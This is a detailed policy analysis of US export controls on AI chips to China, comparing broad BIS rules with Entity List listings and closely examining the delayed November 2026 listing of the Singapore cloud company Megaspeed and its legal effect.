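Comprehensive rules can be short too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed licensing policy for all of China with its six-page January 2026 rule on H200 sales. The rule could be brief because it kept the existing definition of an AI chip and changed only how BIS reviews applications. The Diffusion Rule needed country tiers, quotas and new exceptions, and BIS had to justify each one.

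A listing also requires the End-User Review Committee (ERC) to gather facts about only one company, while a quota for Switzerland requires a view about how much computing power Switzerland should have. Quotas create more opponents, too. In April 2025 seven Republican senators asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the Diffusion Rule, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. They complained of "burdensome constraints on US companies" and warned that other countries would buy cheap Chinese substitutes. A listing hurts the company's suppliers, but it rarely gives a whole industry and dozens of friendly governments a shared reason to object.

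White House review takes time, and it also alerts lobbyists and foreign governments that a rule is coming, because the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) posts the titles of rules it is reviewing. BIS can avoid this by labeling a listing "not significant", and the listed company normally hears nothing until the end of the process.

Listings also create less work later if sellers stop applying for licenses. BIS approved only 16 licenses for listed companies in the last three quarters of 2025. The H200 policy, by contrast, required officials to judge individual sales. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May 11, 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had yet shipped.

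The burden estimates that BIS prints in its rules are little help in comparing the two tools. BIS forecast that suspending the Affiliates Rule would save 245 license applications, and it puts the time for each at 29.7 minutes:

245 × 29.7 ÷ 60 ≈ 121 hours

The estimate comes to about three weeks of one person's work, for a rule that may have covered 20,000 companies in China. It includes only the form, not the hours BIS would spend deciding the applications.

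Listing a company mainly saves BIS work in drafting and in getting other departments to agree. Those savings matter to an agency whose directory named three ERC employees. Public comments add little work, since BIS received 13 on the 41-page rule of December 2024, which was already in force.

### How the replacement rule got stuck

On May 13, 2025, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one. It also issued guidance on Chinese AI chips, on chips for training certain models and on signs of diversion. Jenner & Block describes this guidance as largely a restatement of existing policy.

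The law firm's list of possible replacements included new controls aimed at Southeast Asia and other smuggling hotspots. BIS adopted similar controls a year and a half later, in November 2026.

The White House's OIRA listed a draft rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" as pending from February 26, 2026 (Reuters, *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*). The draft would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026). Under terms being considered, according to a document Reuters saw, foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed their government to give assurances to the US government. For 200,000 chips or more, the foreign country might have had to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees.

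Commerce said on March 5 that officials were discussing how to formalize the approach it took in its chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which had agreed to invest in the United States. It ruled out a return to the Diffusion Rule, and on March 13 it withdrew the draft.

The draft had been on the website for 15 days, and OIRA normally has up to 90, so slow review does not explain the withdrawal. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected differing views within the administration on how to achieve AI supremacy and address national security concerns. This is one person's reading, but it fits the draft's contents. A rule that trades chips for investment is partly trade policy, and officials who mainly want to keep chips from China could easily object to it.

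BIS then had to explain what its non-enforcement policy covered. Its May 31 guidance kept the headquarters test in force because that test predated the Diffusion Rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The guidance settled a question affecting buyers worldwide without a new rule or listing.

The replacement appeared on November 16. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and written the rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS normally writes the EAR itself, so this suggests that the delay had more to do with the lack of a decision by senior officials than with BIS's drafting capacity. During the delay, BIS still published the Affiliates Rule in September 2025 and the H200 rule in January 2026.

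### GAO's decision on the May 2025 announcement

BIS had taken a shortcut of its own when it set aside a comprehensive rule by press release. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether that action was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The act requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it takes effect, and Congress then has 60 days to overturn it by a special procedure.

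GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision dated May 12, finds that the announced policy of not enforcing the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. It finds that the planned repeal in the same announcement was not yet a final action, because Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to carry it out and the Diffusion Rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

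GAO reasoned that Commerce's announcement was a statement of future policy that applied to everyone under the Diffusion Rule. Commerce objected that the announcement only began a longer process, and cited a court test for whether an agency's action is final. GAO answered that the test determines when a private party may sue, not when Congress may review a rule. It also found that telling staff to stop enforcing the rule was not preliminary.

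Commerce also argued that it was only using its enforcement discretion. GAO had accepted this argument in earlier cases. When the Education Department temporarily eased the penalties for missed student loan payments, for example, borrowers still owed the money and interest kept accruing. But GAO found that the rights and obligations in the Diffusion Rule no longer applied in practice. It cited Commerce's own claim that the decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

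The decision had little practical effect, since BIS still did not enforce the Diffusion Rule and repealed it six months later. But GAO's reasoning shows another way that acting against named companies can be easier. The act exempts "rules of particular applicability", which GAO defines as rules addressed to an identified entity that deal with what that entity may do, in light of its own circumstances. A letter to one chip company would seem to qualify. A listing is less certain to qualify, because BIS bases it on facts about a named company but addresses the resulting duty to every seller. GAO did not have to decide whether a listing does.

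### Letters to the chip makers

An is-informed letter can come closer than a listing to replacing a comprehensive rule, because it goes to one of the very few companies that sell advanced AI chips, while a listing names one of thousands of possible buyers.

A letter can have a large effect, as it did with Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China to stay below the October 2023 thresholds. According to an Nvidia securities filing, the government told the company on April 9, 2025, that H20 sales to China now needed a license, and on April 14 that the requirement would last indefinitely. The government's stated concern was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, a use that an existing control already covered. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments.

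To get the same result without the letter, BIS would have had to either add every Chinese company that might buy an H20 to the Entity List, or lower the thresholds in 3A090 through a comprehensive rule and deal with the effect on other chips. The letter was also easy to relax because no published regulation had to change. In July 2025 Nvidia said the government had assured it that licenses would be granted.

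The government has sometimes sent companies letters before issuing a rule. In August 2022 it told Nvidia that the company needed a license to send A100s and H100s to China, and the comprehensive chip rule followed in October. Such a letter stops sales while the agency finishes drafting the rule.

A BIS letter binds only the company that receives it, so a distributor that already holds the chips may not know about it. Other companies can't see the letter's terms unless the recipient discloses them, and while a public company with billions at stake usually will, a private reseller may not. BIS will probably still use such notices more often. National Law Review notes that the November 2026 rule lets BIS require a license by telling a party that certain items pose an unacceptable risk of use in a restricted data center.

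The H20 letter is weak evidence that agencies single out companies when broad rules stall. It went out a month before BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule, and it covered a chip for China, where that rule would not have changed much.

### The list freezes too

BIS stopped adding names to the Entity List in October 2025, whereas it should have added them quickly after May if it used listings as a substitute for a blocked rule. *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say BIS head Jeffrey Kessler has sought to avoid listing Chinese parties since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with China.

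The work on those listings was largely complete. In 2025 the ERC had approved listing more than 100 companies, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory chip maker CXMT, but Commerce had not published the entries. One source said that at least 75 of the companies were Chinese entities in advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and AI models. Another said that officials had also identified dozens of Chinese companies for selling restricted Nvidia chips to universities. For most of these companies, the government had already gathered the evidence and held the vote, the steps that are supposed to determine how much effort a listing takes. Only publication remained, and it was too politically difficult.

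China's reaction suggests why, since its government treats listings as a diplomatic matter in their own right. After the Reuters report, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian accused the United States of abusing the Entity List to suppress Chinese companies. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, described the reported pause as a positive signal for relations. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) notes that both governments had suspended export controls under the truce. Listing DeepSeek would therefore have been a very visible new measure against a famous Chinese company.

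The freeze may have mattered most for little-known companies. One of Reuters' sources made this argument about Chinese suppliers of parts for Russian drones. An American exporter already knows to be careful with DeepSeek, but it may not know what a small trading company does until BIS lists it.

The delay also affected who could buy AI chips. Sellers of H200s must certify that the Entity List does not prohibit the sale, so an AI company that the committee had approved for listing could still be eligible to buy them as long as Commerce had not published its name.

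The truce does not fully explain the pause in listings, because BIS also stopped listing Turkish and Emirati traders, and neither country was a party to the deal. Some of those cases may have involved Chinese suppliers, and the October 2025 round included both Turkish and Chinese names. But BIS may also have become slow at everything. Reuters reports that many people see the missing listings as part of a larger inability at BIS to issue new rules, and cites the unreplaced Diffusion Rule as an example. If they are right, listings and broad rules stalled for related reasons, and BIS could not use one to replace the other.

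### Substitution or coincidence

The table sets the main comprehensive measures beside the listings of the same period.

| Period | Comprehensive measures | Additions to the Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Two rules tightening chip and equipment controls | 13 companies, the same day |
| December 2024 | New rule on equipment and memory | 140 entities, published together with the rule |
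| January 2025 | Diffusion Rule and chip factory rule | Sophgo and Zhipu companies, among others |
| March 2025 | None; Diffusion Rule not yet binding | About 80 |
| May to August 2025 | Diffusion Rule set aside | None |
| September and October 2025 | Affiliates Rule | 32 entities, then 29 entries |
| November 2025 to October 2026 | Affiliates Rule suspended, H200 policy relaxed, draft chip rule withdrawn | None |
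| November 2026 | Rule on rented computing power | Megaspeed and six other companies |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) generally lists more companies when it issues broad rules and fewer when it does not. The pattern of October 2023 recurred in December 2024, when BIS published 140 listings "concurrently" with the comprehensive rule. In November 2026, BIS listed Megaspeed four days after the new rule took effect.

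The best case that BIS listed companies in place of a broad rule is September and October 2025, when it added 61 entries in under four weeks after going four months without replacing the Diffusion Rule. But those entries covered chip designers, drone parts and Turkish traders, which the Diffusion Rule would hardly have touched. The natural substitute would have been to list the Southeast Asian data centers suspected of serving Chinese customers, and BIS did not list Megaspeed until the comprehensive rule was already in force.

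The hundred or so names that the ERC approved in 2025 are more ambiguous evidence. They show that officials in several departments wanted to keep using the list while the chip rule was stuck. But the committee approves names in any ordinary year, so the timing alone doesn't show that officials wanted these names because the rule was stuck. A memo or statement in which an official proposed listings in place of the missing rule would be evidence of that motive, but none is public.

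In place of a rule, the administration mostly used tools that were less public than a listing. It issued guidance, negotiated directly with Gulf governments and decided licenses one by one. None of these required it to publish the name of a Chinese company during the truce. If a stalled rule pushes an agency toward easier tools, diplomatic consequences seem to count toward how easy a tool is, and they made the Entity List hard to use.

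The old claim may still hold when an administration wants to be tougher on China but its departments cannot agree on a general rule. It would then have good reason to list companies, because the ERC can act by majority vote and a listing skips further interagency review. In 2025 and 2026, the administration's leaders were themselves reluctant, so this procedural advantage made little difference.

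### Bills that would take the choice away

Congress is close to writing some chip controls into law, which would leave BIS with less to decide. By December 4, 2026, congressional leaders had cleared three bills for the final version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval on December 3. Both houses still have to pass the defense bill, as they have every year for half a century, and the president has to sign it.

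The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation (including the B200 and B300) to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also has provisions against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) attributes these provisions to the White House. Lau and colleagues, writing a few days before Eastland, describe the updated bill as a permanent ban, so the length may have changed in negotiations.

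The original bill was mainly about oversight. It would have required Commerce to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licenses, and allowed Congress to block a sale by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that version 42 to 2 in January.

The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies had objected through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Shortly before the bills cleared, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its software, which can report where processors are.

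The Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment, would have American officials first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then require the administration to impose controls on foreign toolmakers. Negotiators softened one provision, so toolmakers could still service restricted machines in China with US permission.

These bills would affect BIS's discretion differently. A statutory ban would be harder to trade away than the Affiliates Rule, which BIS suspended with a Federal Register notice. But the ban on Blackwell chips matches a position President Trump has repeatedly supported, and Eastland does not suggest that the ban would end case-by-case review of the weaker H200. The tracking requirement would still need regulations from Commerce, and those could stall like the Diffusion Rule's replacement.

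Congress has also considered forcing BIS to use the list. Senator Pete Ricketts, who sponsored the Match Act, proposed a separate bill that would have required a blacklisting decision within 30 days, according to Gulf News. The Remote Access Security Act, which addresses rented computing power, is still pending in the Senate.

The three current bills could still be dropped from the defense bill. In 2025 lawmakers removed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones for AI chips, after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. But the three bills have survived the stage at which the White House usually seeks its last changes, and the Democrats who will control Congress from January have called for them to pass.

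## Why did it take so long to list Megaspeed?

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and put it on the Entity List on November 23, 2026. If listings are quick, Megaspeed should have been listed much sooner. The government has never fully explained the delay, but the public dates suggest that the formal steps took up very little of that time.

Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud company that buys servers and rents out their computing power. According to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, Bloomberg calculated from trade records that Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment. It rented much of this to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and AI group, the article says. Many Asian data centers had similar arrangements, and Washington allowed them for years, so buying many chips and renting them to a Chinese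 customer was not enough to show a violation. Investigators had to find out whether any servers had been sent somewhere prohibited.

They also had to find out who owned the company. Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, describe Megaspeed as a former spinoff of 7Road, a Chinese gaming business, and report that its ownership has been under investigation for more than a year. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Republican Senator Cotton (2025) called 7Road a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. Ownership matters because, if Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in China, sellers have needed a license for every advanced chip they sent it since November 2023, even for chips that never left Singapore.

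### The sequence

Most of the early dates come from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, posted on November 17, 2026. (Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) dates it to the day before.)

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after its monitoring for chip diversion picks up suspicious activity. |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. |
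| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singapore police inspect the company and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department later takes the lead in a criminal investigation. |
| August 30, 2025 | Alice Huang leaves the company, according to Megaspeed. |
| October 8, 2025 | BIS makes its last additions to the Entity List for 13 months, without Megaspeed. |
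| October 13, 2025 | Cotton writes to Lutnick about Megaspeed. |
| November 13, 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says publicly that other agencies have wanted the listing for months. |
| November 19, 2026 | The rule on rented computing power takes effect. |
| November 23, 2026 | BIS lists Megaspeed and six other companies. |

About 17 months passed between the inspection and the listing. During that time, the main barrier to Megaspeed getting more Nvidia chips was Nvidia's own decision not to sell to it. That decision did not bind server makers or resellers. They could still sell Megaspeed any Nvidia chips they had in stock, and they would not have found its name on the Entity List if they had checked.

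Chris McGuire, an export control specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations who worked on the subject in the Biden White House, says Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025. According to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), McGuire also asked whether Nvidia's ban covered two Megaspeed subsidiaries, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. The joint statement contains neither an answer nor Nvidia's reasons for the ban.

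The criminal investigation might explain some of the delay. Investigators sometimes prefer a suspect to keep trading because new orders provide evidence, and a listing would have alerted Megaspeed to the government's interest. But Megaspeed knew about that interest by June 2025, when American agents came to its offices with the local police. RedState, a conservative site, cites a New York Times report that the Justice Department later asked the Commerce agents to pause their work. In August 2025, Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, had contacted those agents after they declined a meeting, saying that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had led him to believe Nvidia could speak with them. Commerce says its agents followed procedure. Democratic lawmakers are investigating what influence Nvidia had over the case, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*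 (2026).

Even if the Justice Department did ask for a pause, that would not have prevented a listing, because the End-User Review Committee (ERC), unlike prosecutors, does not need proof of a crime.

Lack of evidence is a more respectable explanation for the delay, and Singapore's experience gives it some support. Head Topics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches* reports that Singapore's police investigated suspected false declarations over server purchases and found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offense. The police warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company, and Singapore has barred her from returning. Singapore held her passport for eight months while it sought American help in tracing server shipments, and two people familiar with the case told reporters that Washington's cooperation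 was limited.

However, the evidence that BIS eventually published was very thin. It listed all seven companies because of "the significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in" diverting advanced computing goods to unauthorized users. BIS did not find that any diversion had occurred. It also did not identify any chips or say who might have received them, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. The ERC may have much more evidence in its files, but BIS could have written the same justification in the summer of 2025, and nothing in it suggests that the committee was waiting for a particular discovery.

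The timing owes more to a scandal in November 2026, when reports of an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, whom US officials suspected of spying for China (an accusation Beijing calls groundless), cost him his job for eleven days and made the missing listing a political embarrassment.

### "Commerce has the pen"

Bessent complained on CNBC the day after the resignation that Treasury, War (the Defense Department's current name), State and the US Trade Representative had favored listing Megaspeed for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). He told viewers to ask Commerce about its internal processes. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, also said that State, Treasury and War had supported the listing, according to Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026).

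Commerce has not directly explained the delay in public, and it did not immediately respond to Lotz. The joint statement, released four days later, praises Lutnick's department for its work on the investigation and cites 17 people charged in six chip smuggling cases, but Legal 500 notes that the statement does not mention the Entity List. None of the 17 was identified as a defendant in the Megaspeed case. President Trump gave the clearest explanation, saying that he understood both sides and that Lutnick was simply being careful not to upset China.

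Trump's explanation is consistent with the wider freeze on listings during the trade truce. Although Megaspeed is based in Singapore, it had a Chinese background and one of China's biggest technology companies as a customer. But the explanation does not account for the delay before October 2025, because BIS was still listing Chinese companies that September, three months after its agents had visited Megaspeed.

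If Bessent's account is right, the delay is odd, because the ERC adds companies to the Entity List by majority vote. The table lists the seats on the committee alongside the reported positions.

| Agency | Vote on the committee | Reported position on Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Yes, as chair | Not stated publicly |
| State | Yes | In favor |
| War (Defense) | Yes | In favor |
| Energy | Yes | Not known |
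| Treasury | "Where appropriate" | In favor |
| US Trade Representative | No | In favor |

Of the four agencies Bessent named, only State, War and Treasury can vote. If Treasury took part, the three had a majority of the five votes and could have listed Megaspeed over Commerce's objection. If Treasury did not take part, State and War had two of four votes and, with Commerce opposed, needed Energy's vote for a majority. Nobody has reported what Energy thought.

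It is not publicly known whether the case ever reached a vote. Any department on the committee could have proposed listing Megaspeed, but Commerce, as chair, has no deadline for circulating a proposal, and a company isn't listed until Commerce's bureau, BIS, publishes the rule. BIS had already held back more than 100 names that the committee approved in 2025. Megaspeed may have been among them, in which case Commerce delayed a decision the committee had already made. Alternatively, the departments now blaming Commerce may have complained for months without using their power to file a formal proposal.

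BIS published the listing only ten days after Bessent's interview. Either the committee had already voted, or it voted and BIS drafted the rule within those ten days. Both possibilities support the view that a listing can take very little time, and both show that this speed is of little use if the department in charge does not want to act.

The comprehensive rule on rented computing power was far longer than the Megaspeed listing and affected data centers worldwide, yet it took effect four days earlier. BIS said that Treasury and the National Security Council were behind the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies were split over whether to issue it. Treasury had helped write a rule that covered all of Singapore, even though it had apparently been unable to get Megaspeed listed. This order of events does not fit the usual claim that agencies list companies when they cannot get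 a rule.

### A law to force a decision

Members of Congress had been pressing Commerce to restrict Megaspeed before the listing. On November 15, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Lutnick that the department had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated national security warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. That week, Ricketts proposed a bill that would have given Commerce 30 days to decide whether to list Megaspeed and imposed interim restrictions on it.

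The bill's interim restrictions were probably its more important part. Under the present procedure, a company can keep buying until Commerce acts, so anyone who opposes a listing only has to wait. The bill would have cut Megaspeed off while Commerce decided whether to list it, so delay would have hurt the company.

An obvious objection to interim restrictions is that a company could lose its suppliers before anyone had found anything against it. Companies already get no hearing before they are listed, but a committee at least has to vote first. Interim restrictions lasting only 30 days would have done fairly little harm to a company that Nvidia had refused to supply for over a year, but they could seriously harm a manufacturer that depends on weekly deliveries of American parts.

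The bill became unnecessary once BIS listed Megaspeed, and it would not have affected the 100 or so other names. Ricketts said after the listing that Commerce still needed to explain to Congress why it had taken so long. DeepSeek and CXMT remained off the list.

### Does the listing stop chip sales?

The rule, Federal Register document 2026-23999, names seven companies. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) lists them as Megaspeed International, Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore; MSFusion, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia; and Megaspeed (Thailand). Supplying them with any item subject to the EAR requires a license, with a presumption of denial. None of the entries carries footnote 4, which would have brought many more foreign-made goods under US jurisdiction.

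McGuire wrote that without footnote 4 the listing had "ZERO effect", in a post reproduced by Head Topics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026). He argues that the entries cover only items subject to the EAR, and that BIS has relied on footnote 4 to bring chips made in Taiwan under US jurisdiction when it lists companies in the AI chip business. If he is right, a seller in Taiwan could still ship H100s to Megaspeed.

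BIS rejected this. Its spokesperson, Thomas Wackman, said it was now unlawful to export any advanced AI chips to Megaspeed, wherever they were made. A Commerce official added that existing rules already gave BIS authority over all such chips shipped abroad.

The regulations support BIS. Suppose Megaspeed orders a hundred servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer, each with eight H100s. The chips fall under the advanced computing foreign direct product rule in section 734.9(h), which does not depend on the Entity List. That makes the servers subject to the EAR. Megaspeed's entry covers "all items subject to the EAR," so the order needs a license, and BIS will presume denial. Adding footnote 4 would not change the result for this order.

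McGuire's reading would have been much stronger in late 2024, when the advanced computing rule did not apply to every destination and probably would not have covered chips going from Taiwan to a Singapore company without a Chinese parent. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule introduced a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips, including those that the foreign direct product rule covers, as Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes. In November 2026 BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide scope of section 734.9(h), according to Tom's Hardware. A reader who assumed that the repeal had also ended the worldwide scope would have reached McGuire's conclusion.

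McGuire accepted that the November rule already requires a license for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and asked what a listing without the footnote was for. The listing replaces case-by-case review with a presumption of denial, and it also applies when Megaspeed buys chips for use in other countries. If Megaspeed orders servers for a data center in Japan, which is not among the five countries, the seller needs a license because Megaspeed is the purchaser.

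### What could still get through

Because its listing lacks the footnote, Megaspeed can often still buy goods below the chip thresholds without a license, such as weaker AI chips and network switches made in Taiwan. It needs this kind of equipment to keep its existing data centers running. Still, the omission matters less to BIS than it would have with Sophgo, because Megaspeed buys finished machines rather than designing chips for a foreign factory to make.

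Tom's Hardware could not establish whether BIS left out footnote 4 by mistake or on purpose. BIS also left it out when it listed the Zhipu companies.

The list of names has gaps too, because it does not cover a new Megaspeed subsidiary while the Affiliates Rule is suspended.

The existing entry for PT Megaspeed International is also puzzling. BIS listed it under Malaysia, but "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian limited company, and Malaysia's trade ministry said that only Speedmatrix and MSFusion were Malaysian companies. Since most entries apply in only one country, a seller might wonder whether this one restricts deliveries to Indonesia. This matters because Indonesian police, in a raid linked to the FBI, found empty server racks at a Megaspeed subsidiary, according to a headline on Head Topics. The new country requirement covers Indonesia, at least for advanced chips.

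Goods already on their way could still arrive under the old terms if the shipment was completed within 30 days of November 23. The listing also does not require anyone to return or switch off the chips Megaspeed already has.

### Denials and responses abroad

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that it complies with US export controls. The Justice Department has not charged it.

Apex Enterprise Solutions is a subsidiary of Alibaba, though the rule does not name a parent company. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* reports that Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted advanced chips subject to US restrictions. BIS's grounds for listing Apex are unclear. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links* reports that Apex had provided millions of dollars in capital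 to Megaspeed and that the other five companies were direct affiliates of Megaspeed.

An investment is a plausible reason for suspicion but weak evidence of smuggling, and Alibaba had an ordinary reason to finance a company whose computing power it rented. The listing also adds little to the controls on Apex's access to AI chips. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that companies with a Chinese ultimate parent already needed a license for these chips before November 2026. Apex instead loses the freedom to buy ordinary American goods. The listing does not cover Alibaba's other companies.

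Alibaba said it would use "all legal avenues", but it has few. It can ask the ERC to remove Apex, which takes a unanimous vote, or go to court, where the Esquel ruling leaves little room to dispute BIS's facts. It may do better against the Pentagon, which in June accused it of supporting the Chinese military, because judges can examine the government's reasoning if Alibaba sues.

Singapore's government was conducting its own investigation into Megaspeed and six individuals. The day after the listing, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore was still in discussions with the American authorities and did not want to be "used and abused as a conduit" for getting around US controls.

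Malaysia may have done more than the United States to affect the servers that Megaspeed already owns. Its trade ministry announced that it would advise all the country's data center operators not to provide infrastructure, space or services to the seven companies. An Entity List entry does not generally prevent an operator from renting Megaspeed a building and supplying it with electricity, because neither involves an export. A Malaysian operator that follows the advice could leave Megaspeed with nowhere to run its servers. But the ministry has only promised advice, which an operator with a long contract and a paying tenant may ignore.
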